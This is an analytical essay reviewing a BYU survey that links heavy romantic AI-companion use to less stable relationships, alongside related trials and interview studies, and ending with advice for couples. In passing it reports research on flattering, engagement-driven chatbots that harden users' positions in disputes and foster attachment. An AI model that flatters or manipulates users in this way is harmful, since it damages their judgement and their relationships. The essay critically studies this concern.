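The three stability questions come from RELATE, a long questionnaire about couples. *Differentiation of self and relationship attachment, quality, and stability* (Rodríguez-González, Bell and colleagues, 2023) used the same questions with Spanish and American couples. The questions ask how often the person has thought the relationship might be in trouble, how often the couple has discussed ending it, and how often they have broken up and got back together. Answers run from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and researchers reverse the scores so a high total means a stable relationship.

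The questions set no time limit, so a woman who broke up with her boyfriend twice at 20 and has now been happily married to him for five years would still lose points. In their summary, Willoughby and colleagues link AI companions to "an increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce", but their data cover only past break-ups and doubts about the relationship.

Respondents rated their satisfaction with five areas of their relationship, including physical intimacy and the quality of communication, from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

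It is harder to tell what the communication scale measured. The study describes it as a validated four-item scale of communication with one's partner, but cites an "online self-disclosure scale" by Mýlek, Dedkova and Schouten. *Adolescents’ Online Communication and Self-Disclosure to Online and Offline Acquaintances* describes a scale of that kind, written for a survey of 1,530 Czech teenagers. That scale has four items about how often the teenagers discussed personal things over the internet, such as how they really felt, with answers from "never" to "several times a day".

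If Willoughby and colleagues adapted those items, they measured how often people confide in their partner. Confiding is part of communication, but a couple can confide in each other daily and still argue badly. RELATE's own communication questions are closer to what most readers would expect. The *RELATE Premarital Questionnaire Part 3* includes "My partner understands my feelings" and "I struggle to find words to express myself to my partner".

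The reference could also be a mistake. The Czech survey had a separate set of items on whether it is easier to talk about feelings online, and these closely resemble the BYU questions on whether it is easier to talk to an AI. The authors may have taken their questions from those items and attached the reference to the wrong scale. But the self-disclosure scale has four items, as the BYU communication scale does. Publishing the questionnaire would show whether the reference is a mistake.

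The authors report good reliability for all three scales, with alpha values of .83 to .88. Alpha, which usually has a maximum of 1, measures how closely people's answers to the items on a scale go together. A high value shows that the answers are consistent, but not that the items measure what the scale's name suggests.

### Where "high quality" begins

For each scale, the researchers split the sample into people with a high-quality relationship and people with an "average or low" one, then estimated how likely heavy users were to be in the high group. They did not compare average scores, and they do not give the cut-offs.

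Splitting the scores at a cutoff makes the results easier to describe but discards information. Two people who differ by a single point can end up in different groups, while two people in the same group are treated as identical even if only one is close to divorce. Moving the cutoff can also change the result, so it would help to know whether the researchers chose it before they looked at the data.

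The cutoffs for "high" were clearly in very different places for communication and stability. In the comparison group, 82.4% had "high" communication but only 42.4% had "high" stability. A typical respondent must therefore have been in the high communication group, even though the rest were labeled "average or low". The communication result is mainly about who falls into roughly the bottom fifth, while the stability result is about who reaches roughly the top two-fifths.

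### The regression and its controls

The authors adjusted for age, sexual orientation, sex, education and religious attendance. They don't name their method, but the odds and predicted probabilities they report are the usual output of logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. For stability, the equation would be:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × heavy use + terms for the controls

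Here *p* is the probability of a highly stable relationship, and "heavy use" is 1 for heavy users and 0 for everyone else. The constant *a* sets the starting level, and *b* is the difference associated with heavy use among people who are alike on all five controls. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power *b* gives the odds ratio, from which the reported 46% comes.

The regression leaves out several plausible controls, which would not all change the result in the same direction if added.

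- **Mental health.** Willoughby's earlier survey found a small association between romantic AI use and depression. Depression also tends to go with relationship problems, so part of the stability gap may reflect poorer mental health among heavy users.
- **Relationship length.** A couple who have been together for eight years have had more time to break up and reunite than a couple who met last spring. If heavy users have been with their partners longer, they could look less stable for that reason alone. Adjusting for age deals with only part of this.
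- **Marital status.** Married respondents were more likely than dating ones to use companions often. If married people also score higher on stability, as one would expect, leaving marriage out has probably made the gap look smaller than it is.
- **Pornography use.** Heavy users reported more of it, and the authors cite research linking pornography to thoughts of leaving a partner. Some of the gap could therefore be associated with pornography and not with chatbots.

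The researchers recorded marital status and pornography use, so they could add both to the model without collecting new data. Even a complete set of controls would not show whether the AI use or the relationship problems came first.

### From odds to probabilities

Odds compare the people who have something with the people who don't. According to the model, 42.4% of people in the comparison group have a highly stable relationship and 57.6% do not. The odds are:

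42.4 ÷ 57.6 = 0.74

In other words, there are 74 people in highly stable relationships for every 100 who are not. Among heavy users, 28.2% have a highly stable relationship and 71.8% do not:

28.2 ÷ 71.8 = 0.39

Dividing 0.39 by 0.74 gives an odds ratio of about 0.53, so the odds are 47% lower. This matches the study's 46%, apart from rounding. The probability falls from 42.4% to 28.2%, a drop of 14 percentage points, or about one-third.

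The table gives the same calculation for all three outcomes. The ranges in brackets are rough 95% margins of error, calculated from the group sizes as though this were a random sample. The study doesn't report margins of error.

| High-quality outcome | Everyone else | Heavy users | Difference in percentage points | Relative change in probability | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14 (−21 to −8) | −33% | −47% (reported as 46%) |
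| Communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −9 (−15 to −2) | −10% | −40% |
| Satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +8 (+1 to +14) | +15% | +36% |

Odds and probabilities are almost the same for rare events. If a risk falls from 2% to 1%, both fall by about half. When an outcome is common, as all three are here, the odds change by a much larger percentage than the probability.

For satisfaction, Willoughby and colleagues correctly use the term "odds", reporting that the odds of being highly satisfied were 36% higher. For stability and communication, they switch to "likelihood", which most readers will take to mean probability. A few paragraphs later, they describe the stability result as a 14% decrease in likelihood, by which they mean 14 percentage points. A reader could reasonably wonder whether the decrease was 46% or 14%.

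Three of the study's authors repeated the "likelihood" wording for both results in their essay for the Institute for Family Studies. AfroTech then reported that users were "46% less likely" to describe their relationships as stable, a natural reading of that wording. The correct figure is about a third.

The communication result is even easier to misread. Nearly three-quarters of heavy users have good communication, although a "40% decrease in the likelihood" suggests that it is rare among them. They are about 10% less likely than everyone else to have good communication (73.9% versus 82.4%) and about 50% more likely to lack it (26.1% versus 17.6%). Both comparisons are accurate, so it is best to give the percentages themselves.

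These differences also represent few people. Among the 219 heavy users, the 14-point gap in stability amounts to about 31 people, the communication gap to about 19, and the satisfaction gap to about 17. The stability gap is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the satisfaction gap only just reaches statistical significance in this rough calculation.

### Whether the satisfaction result holds up

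*The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction* (Hakala, 2026), a master's thesis by one of the study's authors, gives another reason to be careful about the satisfaction results. It also analysed 2,431 young adults in relationships, evidently the same sample. It used structural equation modelling, which estimates several links at once, and again found that people who used AI companions more had less stable relationships.

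But Hakala found no significant direct link with satisfaction except at high levels of perceived realism (how real the companion seems to the user). The strength of the link with stability also depended on perceived realism. The thesis is not independent confirmation, because it uses the same data, but it reproduced the stability finding with a different method. It did not reproduce the general satisfaction finding.

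In a follow-up analysis, Willoughby and colleagues tested the five satisfaction items separately and found that physical intimacy was the only one with which heavy users were more likely to be satisfied. Describing heavy users as happier with physical intimacy would therefore be more accurate than describing them as happier with the relationship as a whole. Testing five items separately also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

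### Why satisfaction might rise while stability falls

Satisfaction and stability can differ because, as Rodríguez-González and colleagues point out, some people stay in relationships they don't enjoy, while others are fairly satisfied but still open to finding someone better. In surveys, though, ratings of different parts of a relationship usually rise and fall together. For *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) gave 3,439 Americans questions from 34 common relationship measures. A single factor, the person's overall feeling about the relationship, accounted for most of what the measures had in common.

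People seem to answer specific questions partly from this general feeling. A woman who is happy with her husband may say that he listens well without thinking of any particular conversation. The lower scores for stability and communication in the BYU study may therefore mostly reflect the same general discontent. That makes the higher satisfaction score more puzzling, because this discontent should have lowered it too. But Kim and colleagues also found that sexual evaluations were partly distinct from other evaluations of the relationship, which fits a difference confined to physical intimacy.

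Willoughby and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have a "fragile satisfaction". For example, a man might argue with his girlfriend about money, then spend the evening with an AI companion that takes his side. He feels better, and if surveyed the next day, he would say he is satisfied. But the couple still haven't dealt with the money problem. Over time, he may start to want a human partner who understands him as well as the AI seems to, making the relationship less stable.

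This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the results for the individual items very well. If AI companions made people feel better by helping them avoid difficult conversations, heavy users should also have been more satisfied with communication, which was one of the five items. The study also suggests that a companion may offer quick sexual satisfaction. That is closer to the results, but it isn't obvious why sexual satisfaction from a chatbot would make someone rate physical intimacy with their partner more highly.

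Another possible explanation is that some respondents chose high answers throughout. This is an inference from the wording of the questions, and no published analysis has tested it. Someone who always picks the top of the scale would say they "often" chat and role-play with an AI, which puts them in the heavy-use group. They would also say they were "very satisfied" with their relationship and had "very often" thought it was in trouble. Because researchers reverse the scores for answers about trouble, the relationship would look unstable. Such respondents are plausible, given Pew's evidence of yea-saying in opt-in panels.

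A simple calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose 15% of the heavy users, about 33 people, always choose high answers, and the other 85% are exactly like the comparison group. The expected results for heavy users are:

Satisfaction: (0.15 × 100%) + (0.85 × 49.3%) = 56.9%

Stability: (0.15 × 0%) + (0.85 × 42.4%) = 36.0%

The satisfaction figure exactly matches the one the study reported, so 33 careless respondents, 1.4% of the whole sample, would be enough to produce the entire satisfaction result. But they would lower stability by only 6 of the 14 points. To explain the whole stability gap, about a third of the heavy users would have to be careless. The other two-thirds would then have to be much less satisfied than the comparison group but just as stable, which is hard to believe.

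The communication result may also count against this explanation, depending on what the scale asked. If it asked how often people confide in their partner, high answers would look like good communication, and the same 33 people would raise the heavy users' figure to 85%, above the 73.9% the study found. If it asked about communication problems, the 33 people would lower the figure to 70%, more than enough to explain the gap.

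The remaining evidence is mixed. People who always choose high answers should report more satisfaction on all five items, but the authors found a difference on only one. They also removed some respondents who consistently chose the highest or lowest values. However, Hakala found the link with satisfaction only at high levels of perceived realism, and someone who chooses high answers would also rate the AI as highly realistic.

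Careless high answers could easily account for the small rise in satisfaction, but probably not for most of the fall in stability. The researchers could test this by counting how many heavy users said they were very satisfied in every area and had also very often thought the relationship was in trouble. If the satisfaction gap disappeared when those people were removed, there would be little need for the idea of "fragile satisfaction".

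### Sexual behaviour

The simplest explanation for heavy users' greater satisfaction with physical intimacy may be that they have more sex. The researchers compared the two groups' average scores for three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Heavy users | Everyone else | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masturbation | 3.36 | 2.46 | < .001 |
| Pornography use | 2.94 | 2.17 | < .001 |
| Intercourse with partner | 1.97 | 1.76 | .009 |

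The report doesn't define the points on these scales, so the scores can't be converted into times per week or month. It also doesn't state whether the averages are adjusted for the controls. The difference in intercourse frequency is much smaller than the other two, but it goes against the idea that heavy users have generally replaced partnered sex.

The difference may also arise because the group includes only people who often role-play romantically or sexually. It probably contains more people with a strong interest in sex, who might have sex more often and enjoy it more whether or not they used a chatbot. Adding frequency of intercourse to the satisfaction model would show how much of the difference this explains.

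## Whether AI companions harm relationships or troubled couples turn to them

Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the AI companion or the unstable relationship came first, although they write in a heading that secret soulmates "decrease" stability. In their conclusion, they lean toward the opposite explanation, writing that AI companions appear "particularly attractive" to people whose relationships are already poor. They also concede that most of their ideas about how companions disrupt relationships are untested.

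The 14-point gap in stability has three possible causes. Using a companion may damage the relationship, people in troubled relationships may seek one out, or something else, such as loneliness, may lead to both. A fourth view, held by most users in the survey, is that companions help, but this cannot explain the gap. More than one of these may be true, even of the same couple.

### How a companion could damage a relationship

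The authors begin their argument that AI companions do harm by calling romantic exchanges with an AI "counterfeit", meaning a fraudulent imitation of something valuable. They say long relationships are good for people because partners support each other and work through their differences. A chatbot user decides what to discuss, how, and for how long, and never has to give anything back. The authors consider even that control partly an illusion because companies design companions to keep people attached and using the product.

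They describe two ways AI companions could harm a human relationship. A user may start to compare a tired or irritable partner with an AI that is never tired or irritable. A user may also confide in the AI instead of having the difficult conversation at home, as in their idea of "fragile satisfaction". Engagement-driven design would make both problems worse by increasing the time users spend with the AI.

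Some experimental evidence supports the point about confiding. Chen and Hiniker cite research in which a single conversation with a flattering AI left people more convinced they were right in a dispute and less willing to repair it. An agreeable chatbot could plausibly have the same effect on a woman who describes a quarrel with her husband, and she might have such conversations every week.

If AI companions harm relationships, users' relationships should look much like other people's before they start using a companion and get worse afterwards. Heavier use should lead to a faster decline, and stopping should bring at least some recovery. The human partner should also notice the change, perhaps as distance or impatience, even if they don't know the reason.

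### Replies to the "counterfeit" argument

Willoughby and colleagues may be right that a chatbot cannot provide the benefits of a spouse, but it doesn't follow that talking to one takes those benefits away from someone who is married. A novel can't provide them either, and reading one doesn't in itself deprive a married reader of them. The argument that AI companions harm relationships also assumes that users give them time, attention or patience that would otherwise have gone to their partners. That is a factual claim and could be false.

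One-sidedness is not always a defect. A therapist listens without asking for comfort in return, and the client may be easier to live with afterwards. But a good therapist also challenges the client, which many AI companions rarely do.

Another reply is that the exchange is less one-sided than it looks. *The AI Amplifier Effect* reviews work suggesting a "functional" reciprocity, in which the user's messages shape the AI's replies and those replies shape what the user does next. Several of its interviewees had deleted the instructions that set their companion's personality because giving it orders had started to feel like bullying. But the study also notes that conflict between humans comes from two independent wills, whereas an AI resists only within limits the user has set or allowed. This weakens the reply, because Willoughby and colleagues think users miss out on practice in dealing with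 someone who really wants something else.

Users' experiences support both sides. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said he did most of the talking and never really asked how his companion felt. Another said that constant validation had left her less able to comfort other people. But a third learned from a chatbot to tell a boyfriend when she was angry instead of letting it build up and exploding.

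### Why people in troubled relationships might turn to one

An AI companion is always available and cannot leave, so it should appeal most to people whose partners are distant, critical or thinking of leaving. Willoughby and colleagues write that many users' reasons seem tied to unmet needs in their current relationship. If so, using the chatbot is a symptom of the couple's problems, and taking it away would not solve them. Users' relationships should also be worse than average before they start using a companion, and their use should rise after quarrels or talk of separation.

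The stability questions had no time limit, which somewhat favours this explanation. If a couple split up and reunited in 2021, and the man first tried an AI girlfriend in 2024, the AI cannot have caused the split, but his answers would still strengthen the link between AI use and instability.

Heavy users were slightly more satisfied with their relationships than everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unhappy partners seek out AI companions. People may still turn to an AI when they doubt that their relationship will last, even though they enjoy much of it.

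### What could lie behind both

Loneliness and distress could make someone both harder to live with and more drawn to a chatbot. A person can be lonely in a marriage, particularly after moving to a new city or losing friends. Compulsive sexual behaviour, where someone keeps returning to sexual activity despite wanting to stop, could also lead to both explicit role-play with an AI and trouble with a partner.

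The BYU data give this explanation limited support. Heavy users masturbated more and used more pornography, but frequency alone doesn't establish compulsion. The study reports no measure of loneliness or of whether anyone had tried to stop. Depression alone probably doesn't account for the whole gap, given its small link with romantic AI use in Willoughby's earlier survey.

Interviews suggest that distress often precedes AI companion use. For *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto team interviewed 13 people with AI companions. About half described past trauma. Eight said, without being asked, that they were neurodivergent (autistic or with ADHD), and they saw this as a key reason the AI relationship suited them. The participants were volunteers from online communities and TikTok, so these proportions don't apply to users in general, but trauma and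 neurodivergence are the kinds of differences between users and non-users that the BYU controls would miss.

If a third factor explains the gap between users and non-users, that gap should shrink when researchers compare people who are equally lonely or distressed. Starting or stopping using an AI companion should also make little difference to the couple.

### What users mean by "enhance" and "replace"

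Of the partnered people in the BYU survey who used AI companions, 68% said they did so because they believed it enhanced their real-life relationships, but 54% said they used companions to replace specific human relationships. These figures total 122%, so at least 22% of users gave both answers if both percentages refer to the same group.

| Answer | Men who use companions | Women who use companions |
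|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree that companions enhance human relationships | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Companions "sometimes" or "often" replace specific human relationships | 60.2% | 48.6% |
| "Often" only | 21.3% | 13.3% |

Most of the 54% chose "sometimes", and only about 17% of users said a companion often replaces a human relationship. The wording also doesn't specify which relationship. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that people are filling gaps in their real-life relationships, but a married man might be replacing a friend who moved away, an ex, or a father he no longer speaks to, rather than his wife.

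About a third of women said companions never replace human relationships and another third said they sometimes do, while fewer chose "rarely". The authors found this striking and suggest that there may be distinct groups of women, some enriching their relationships and others replacing parts of them. Another possibility is that people find "rarely" an unnatural answer to this question, since men also chose it less often than "never" or "sometimes", though the difference was smaller.

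The 68% is weak evidence that companions help. It is based on what users believed, and people tend to think well of habits they have chosen. The study did not survey their partners. A tendency to agree with survey statements could also have raised both percentages, which might explain some of the overlap. If companions do help, couples should become more stable after one partner starts using one, or at least decline less than similar couples, and the other partner should agree that things have improved.

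### What users describe in interviews

Chen and Hiniker, at the University of Washington, interviewed 16 participants, 12 of whom later reviewed their chats to document key moments. The accounts they heard fit all of these explanations. One woman turned to her AI companion while her boyfriend was trying to break up with her. Another said that talking to her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that", though she didn't think it was a big problem. A third started using one after a break-up and deleted the app about two months later, once she was seeing more of her friends.

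Several thought they had benefited. One man said he would be a better boyfriend in future because his AI companion had encouraged him to have a life of his own, which a previous girlfriend had not done. A woman called her relationship with her companion a trial run and believed the confidence it gave her had helped her make friends at college.

Expectations of partners also rose, for better and worse. Some participants realised they wanted a partner who listens. One man wanted a future partner to be "a little more obedient", like the companion he had created, but admitted this was unrealistic. Another judged people against Grok as the "perfect model". One woman felt she could now accept a marriage without love because she had already had her ideal relationship with an AI.

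Stopping was often difficult. Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companion and five of those went back. One woman who couldn't stay away for more than a few days said it "feels like taking drugs". Others stopped without much trouble when their exams ended or their social lives improved. Chen and Hiniker present all of these as participants' perceptions, not measured effects.

Lee and colleagues' participants were more positive about the effect on human partners. Five or six of the 13 interviewees had a human partner (the paper gives both numbers). One included the AI in some of the couple's intimate moments, and another turned to it when her husband was away. Three said that venting to the AI allowed them to treat other people in a healthier way. But one husband had asked his spouse to end the AI relationship, and the spouse replied that it took nothing away from him. The interviewers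 heard only the spouse's side, and he may have disagreed.

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, researchers interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community. One participant said her relationship with her human partner had improved after the AI relieved her stress. Another called her husband "the daily necessity" and her AI her soulmate. A third said she had become more selfish, and that her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed. The therapist had first suggested chatting with AI to ease her emotions, but later advised her to rely on it less.

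The researchers propose that an AI companion amplifies whatever the user brings to it. It speeds progress for people who are working on their problems and makes avoidance easier for people who aren't. This would explain why the stories differ so much. It would also mean that an average effect of zero in a larger study could conceal many couples who were helped and many who were harmed. As it stands, though, the idea is hard to disprove, because any outcome can be attributed afterwards to a tendency the user already had. To test it, researchers would have to measure that tendency first and then predict who would do badly.

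### What randomised trials found

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which chatbot, so lonely or unhappy people end up evenly spread between the groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They varied whether participants used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on outcomes such as loneliness, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse.

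The trial's results raise a question similar to the one in the BYU survey. Heavier use was associated with poorer outcomes, but outcomes did not differ between the types of use the researchers assigned. People who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out that long hours of use do harm.

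In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or, as a comparison without AI, play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later.

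People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The scale measured only the size of the impact, so someone who found Replika very helpful scored the same as someone who found it very harmful. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to see Replika as humanlike. At least 62% of the participants were married, living with a partner, or dating, so the researchers could have asked about romantic relationships in particular, but their impact questions covered only social interactions in general and relationships with family and friends.

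The largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested the kind of design that worries Willoughby and colleagues. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They directly altered the model's internal activity to set how relationship-seeking its behavior was, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and personal). At the warm end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life.

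Warm versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment, however, grew. People who talked to warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues calculated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11 people.

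This supports part of the argument about engagement, and it can happen without the company intending it. Developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of about 0.5, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

But they found no effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warm versions, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. Making an AI warmer is therefore unlikely to cause much general harm to people's social lives, at least within a month. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of using an AI at all, because both groups used one.

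None of these three trials measured what happened between romantic partners. Participants also talked to an assigned chatbot for a few minutes a day, while heavy users in the BYU study chose to role-play with an AI lover, possibly for years. The trials are good evidence that brief contact with a friendly AI does not quickly damage most people's social lives, but much weaker evidence about people in committed relationships who regularly spend their evenings with an AI partner.

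### What studies over a year found

Longer studies follow people who use chatbots by choice. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when the study measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

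Lonely people may therefore turn to chatbots and end up lonelier. Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analyses were exploratory, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Results from the broader measure favour the view that the loneliness comes first. That measure is probably more reliable than a single question, because a bad day can easily sway someone's answer.

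Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Heavier use at the start was linked to lower well-being later only indirectly, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did had lower well-being a year later. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association with lower well-being.

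One would expect that pattern if chatbots displace human company. But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so a person might instead have turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away. The indirect links were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and only about 3% to 4% of those still using chatbots described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

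Together, the two studies make it more likely that chatbot use and relationship problems contribute to each other than that chatbots cause all the harm. But both studies concern loneliness and well-being, and a couple can break up even if neither partner is lonely.

### How far the comparison with pornography holds

Willoughby and colleagues fill the gap in evidence with an analogy to pornography. They cite two decades of research linking it to unrealistic expectations about sex, dissatisfaction with a partner, and thoughts of leaving, and they expect a similar pattern with AI companions. Researchers have had longer to study whether pornography causes these problems, so their work is a useful guide to what better evidence on AI companions would look like.

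*Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* followed couples over three waves and compared each person with themselves at other times, which removes lasting differences between people, such as a strong sex drive or a religious upbringing. When men's pornography use increased, their partners' sexual satisfaction fell by a standardised 0.23. Changes in women's use made no clear difference to their partners. The result for men is decent evidence of harm, although a man might also use more pornography because his partner has lost interest in sex.

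Among teenagers, pornography use and low sexual satisfaction seem to cause each other. *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions*, a review, describes a study that surveyed 1,052 Dutch adolescents three times, six months apart. Pornography use lowered later sexual satisfaction, and low satisfaction raised later pornography use. A single survey would have shown a correlation but not the effects in each direction.

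Kohut, Dobson and colleagues (2021), in *But What's Your Partner Up to?*, argue that at least some of the apparent harm pornography does to relationships comes from partners differing in how much they use it, not from exposure itself. A couple may be fine when both partners watch it, separately or together, but may have problems when only one does. If AI companions work the same way, the partner's habits and attitudes would matter as much as how many hours the user spends with one, but the BYU survey covered only one member of each couple.

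The analogy with pornography holds best for sexual use of companions. Both are private and offer someone who never refuses, and heavy users of companions tend to use more pornography. The analogy works less well for differences between men and women. *Are pornography use motivations related to behaviors toward the romantic partner?*, a daily diary study of couples, summarises earlier findings as mixed. Overall, men's solitary use went with lower commitment and intimacy, but women's went with higher intimacy. Nobody knows which pattern women who chat with AI boyfriends would follow, and women make up about half of the regular users in the BYU survey.

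Unlike a video, an AI companion can respond to what a user tells it about his marriage. This could make it more harmful than pornography when it remembers his complaints about his wife and agrees with them, or less harmful when it helps him work out how to apologise to her.

Heavy users in the BYU study were more satisfied with physical intimacy, which seems to contradict the analogy. But the couples study measured the other partner's satisfaction, and a man might be content with his sex life while his girlfriend grows unhappy with hers. Researchers would need to question both partners to find out whether this happens.

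### The study that would decide

A better study would recruit a random sample of couples from a probability-based panel and survey the partners separately about every three months for at least two years. Each person would report on how many of the past 30 days they had chatted romantically with an AI, and for how long, rather than choosing an answer such as "often". Researchers would measure loneliness, depression, compulsive sexual behaviour and pornography use in every survey, and record actual separations.

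The analysis would then compare each couple with its own usual level, using two equations:

stability now = couple's usual level + *a* × stability last time + *b* × AI use last time

AI use now = user's usual level + *c* × AI use last time + *d* × stability last time

If companions harm relationships, stability will fall after use rises, making *b* negative. If troubled partners turn to companions, use will rise after stability falls, making *d* negative. If some lasting trait causes both companion use and instability, *b* and *d* will be near zero even though users' relationships are less stable on average. If companions help, *b* will be positive. The Dutch teenagers' results suggest that *b* and *d* could easily both be negative.

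Even this design could give misleading results. A woman who has privately decided to leave may start an AI romance in March but not admit her doubts in a survey until June, so her AI use would appear to come first. Her partner's answers might reveal the trouble earlier, which is another reason to survey both partners. Temporary shocks such as losing a job could also affect AI use and the relationship at different speeds.

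The main obstacle is size. If 5% of the people recruited are regular users, there are 19 non-users for each one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users needed is roughly:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ 19] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of users with some outcome, and *p*₂ is the share of non-users with the same outcome. With the BYU stability figures of 28.2% and 42.4%, the formula gives 84 users. Dividing that by 0.05 gives about 1,680 couples.

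That would only confirm that the gap exists. Finding out whether users break up more often takes far more couples, because most couples don't break up in any given year. The table uses hypothetical breakup rates of 10% a year for non-users and 15% for users. The last row counts only people who start using a companion during the study, assumed to be 2%, because they are the only users whose relationships the researchers can observe beforehand.

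| Difference to detect | Users needed | Couples needed at the end | Couples at the start if 80% stay | Couples at the start if 37% stay, as in Zhang and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stability: 28.2% of users, 42.4% of non-users | 84 | 1,680 | 2,100 | 4,500 |
| Break-ups in a year: 15% of users, 10% of non-users | 415 | 8,300 | 10,400 | 22,300 |
| The same break-up rates, new users only | 406 | 20,300 | 25,400 | 54,700 |

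Researchers could cut the cost by screening a large panel and then following every regular user alongside three similar non-users. For the break-up comparison in the second row, they would need to screen about 9,900 people but follow only about 2,000 couples to the end, fewer than the number of individuals in the BYU survey. However, they would lose most of the new users, who provide the clearest evidence on whether AI use or relationship trouble came first.

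A trial might answer the question with fewer people. Researchers could ask regular users to stop and randomly choose who stops first, since it would be hard to justify assigning happily married people an AI romantic companion. With about 350 couples, half in each group, they could detect a moderately small change of 0.3 standard deviations in relationship quality if people kept to the plan. The couples would have to agree to take part, which would rule out most secret users. The trial would also have to last beyond the first difficult weeks, because some of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely as soon as they gave up their companions. In a short trial, researchers could mistake that loneliness for evidence that the companions had been helping.

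## What couples, therapists, companies and lawmakers can do

Couples and therapists can act on weaker evidence than lawmakers can. If Tom and Maya, the engaged couple in the earlier example, agree on limits they don't need, they lose only the time they spent talking, but a law binds everyone, including people whose chatbots do them no harm. Lawmakers have also focused on children so far, while everyone in Willoughby and colleagues' survey was at least 18.

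### Couples

A couple can treat AI chats as private, rule them out, or allow them within limits. Privacy suits partners who already leave each other's diaries and browsing alone, provided both know that this includes romantic chatbots. A ban is easier to understand, but it gives a partner who breaks it a reason to hide the chats. Limits take more talking and leave more to argue about. None of the research described above compared couples who took different approaches, so the choice depends mostly on what both partners can accept.

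Willoughby and colleagues favour openness, reasoning that healthy relationships rely on honest disclosure. This is a convincing reason to tell a partner that a companion exists and what it is for, but a less convincing reason to share every message. Maya can know that Tom has an AI girlfriend, and that some of the chats are explicit, without reading them.

It is usually better for the user to raise the subject than for the partner to find the chats. "I've been talking to ChatGPT" is too vague, since it could mean recipes. Tom would do better to say that he role-plays with a character most nights, that some of it is sexual, and that he has complained to it about their arguments. He also shouldn't assume that Maya will shrug it off because he would. Fike quotes a woman on Reddit who had found out that her husband was interested in AI girlfriends. She knew they weren't real, she wrote, but "my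 feelings did not care". (Anyone who fears a violent or controlling reaction should get advice before disclosing anything.)

The sexologist Angie Rowntree, whom Fike cites, advises couples to discuss what they are comfortable with, including whether sexual conversations with a chatbot cross a line. Couples may need separate answers for text and images, because images can involve real people. Willoughby and colleagues ask what happens when someone generates sexual media depicting a version of their real partner. Their survey doesn't show this, but asking for that partner's consent first seems like the minimum.

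The evidence supports limiting what people confide in a chatbot more strongly than it supports limiting sexual chat with one. Research that Chen and Hiniker cite found that a flattering chatbot can harden someone's position in a dispute, so it makes sense to take a quarrel to the partner first. Details about a partner, such as health or family troubles, are partly that partner's to share. Couples can also talk about money, since some respondents paid for specialised software, though the study doesn't report how much.

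Suppose Maya can tolerate the explicit chats but hates the idea of Tom complaining about her. They might agree to try this for six weeks:

- Tom can role-play with invented characters, including sexually, for up to 30 minutes on four nights a week.
- He makes no images of Maya or of anyone else they know.
- He can tell the chatbot that he had a bad day, but nothing about Maya's health, her family or their arguments. He takes an argument to her within a day.
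- He spends no more than $15 a month, from his own account.
- Maya doesn't read the chats. If she asks about them, he answers truthfully, and he tells her without waiting for a question if he starts to feel attached.
- Either of them can call it off.

Tom would know if he had broken most of these terms, unlike a vague rule such as "don't let it get out of hand". The exception is the term about attachment, because he has to notice that he is attached and then admit it. The six-week limit gives Maya a natural point to change her mind, which the boyfriend in one of the Reddit accounts did "out of nowhere".

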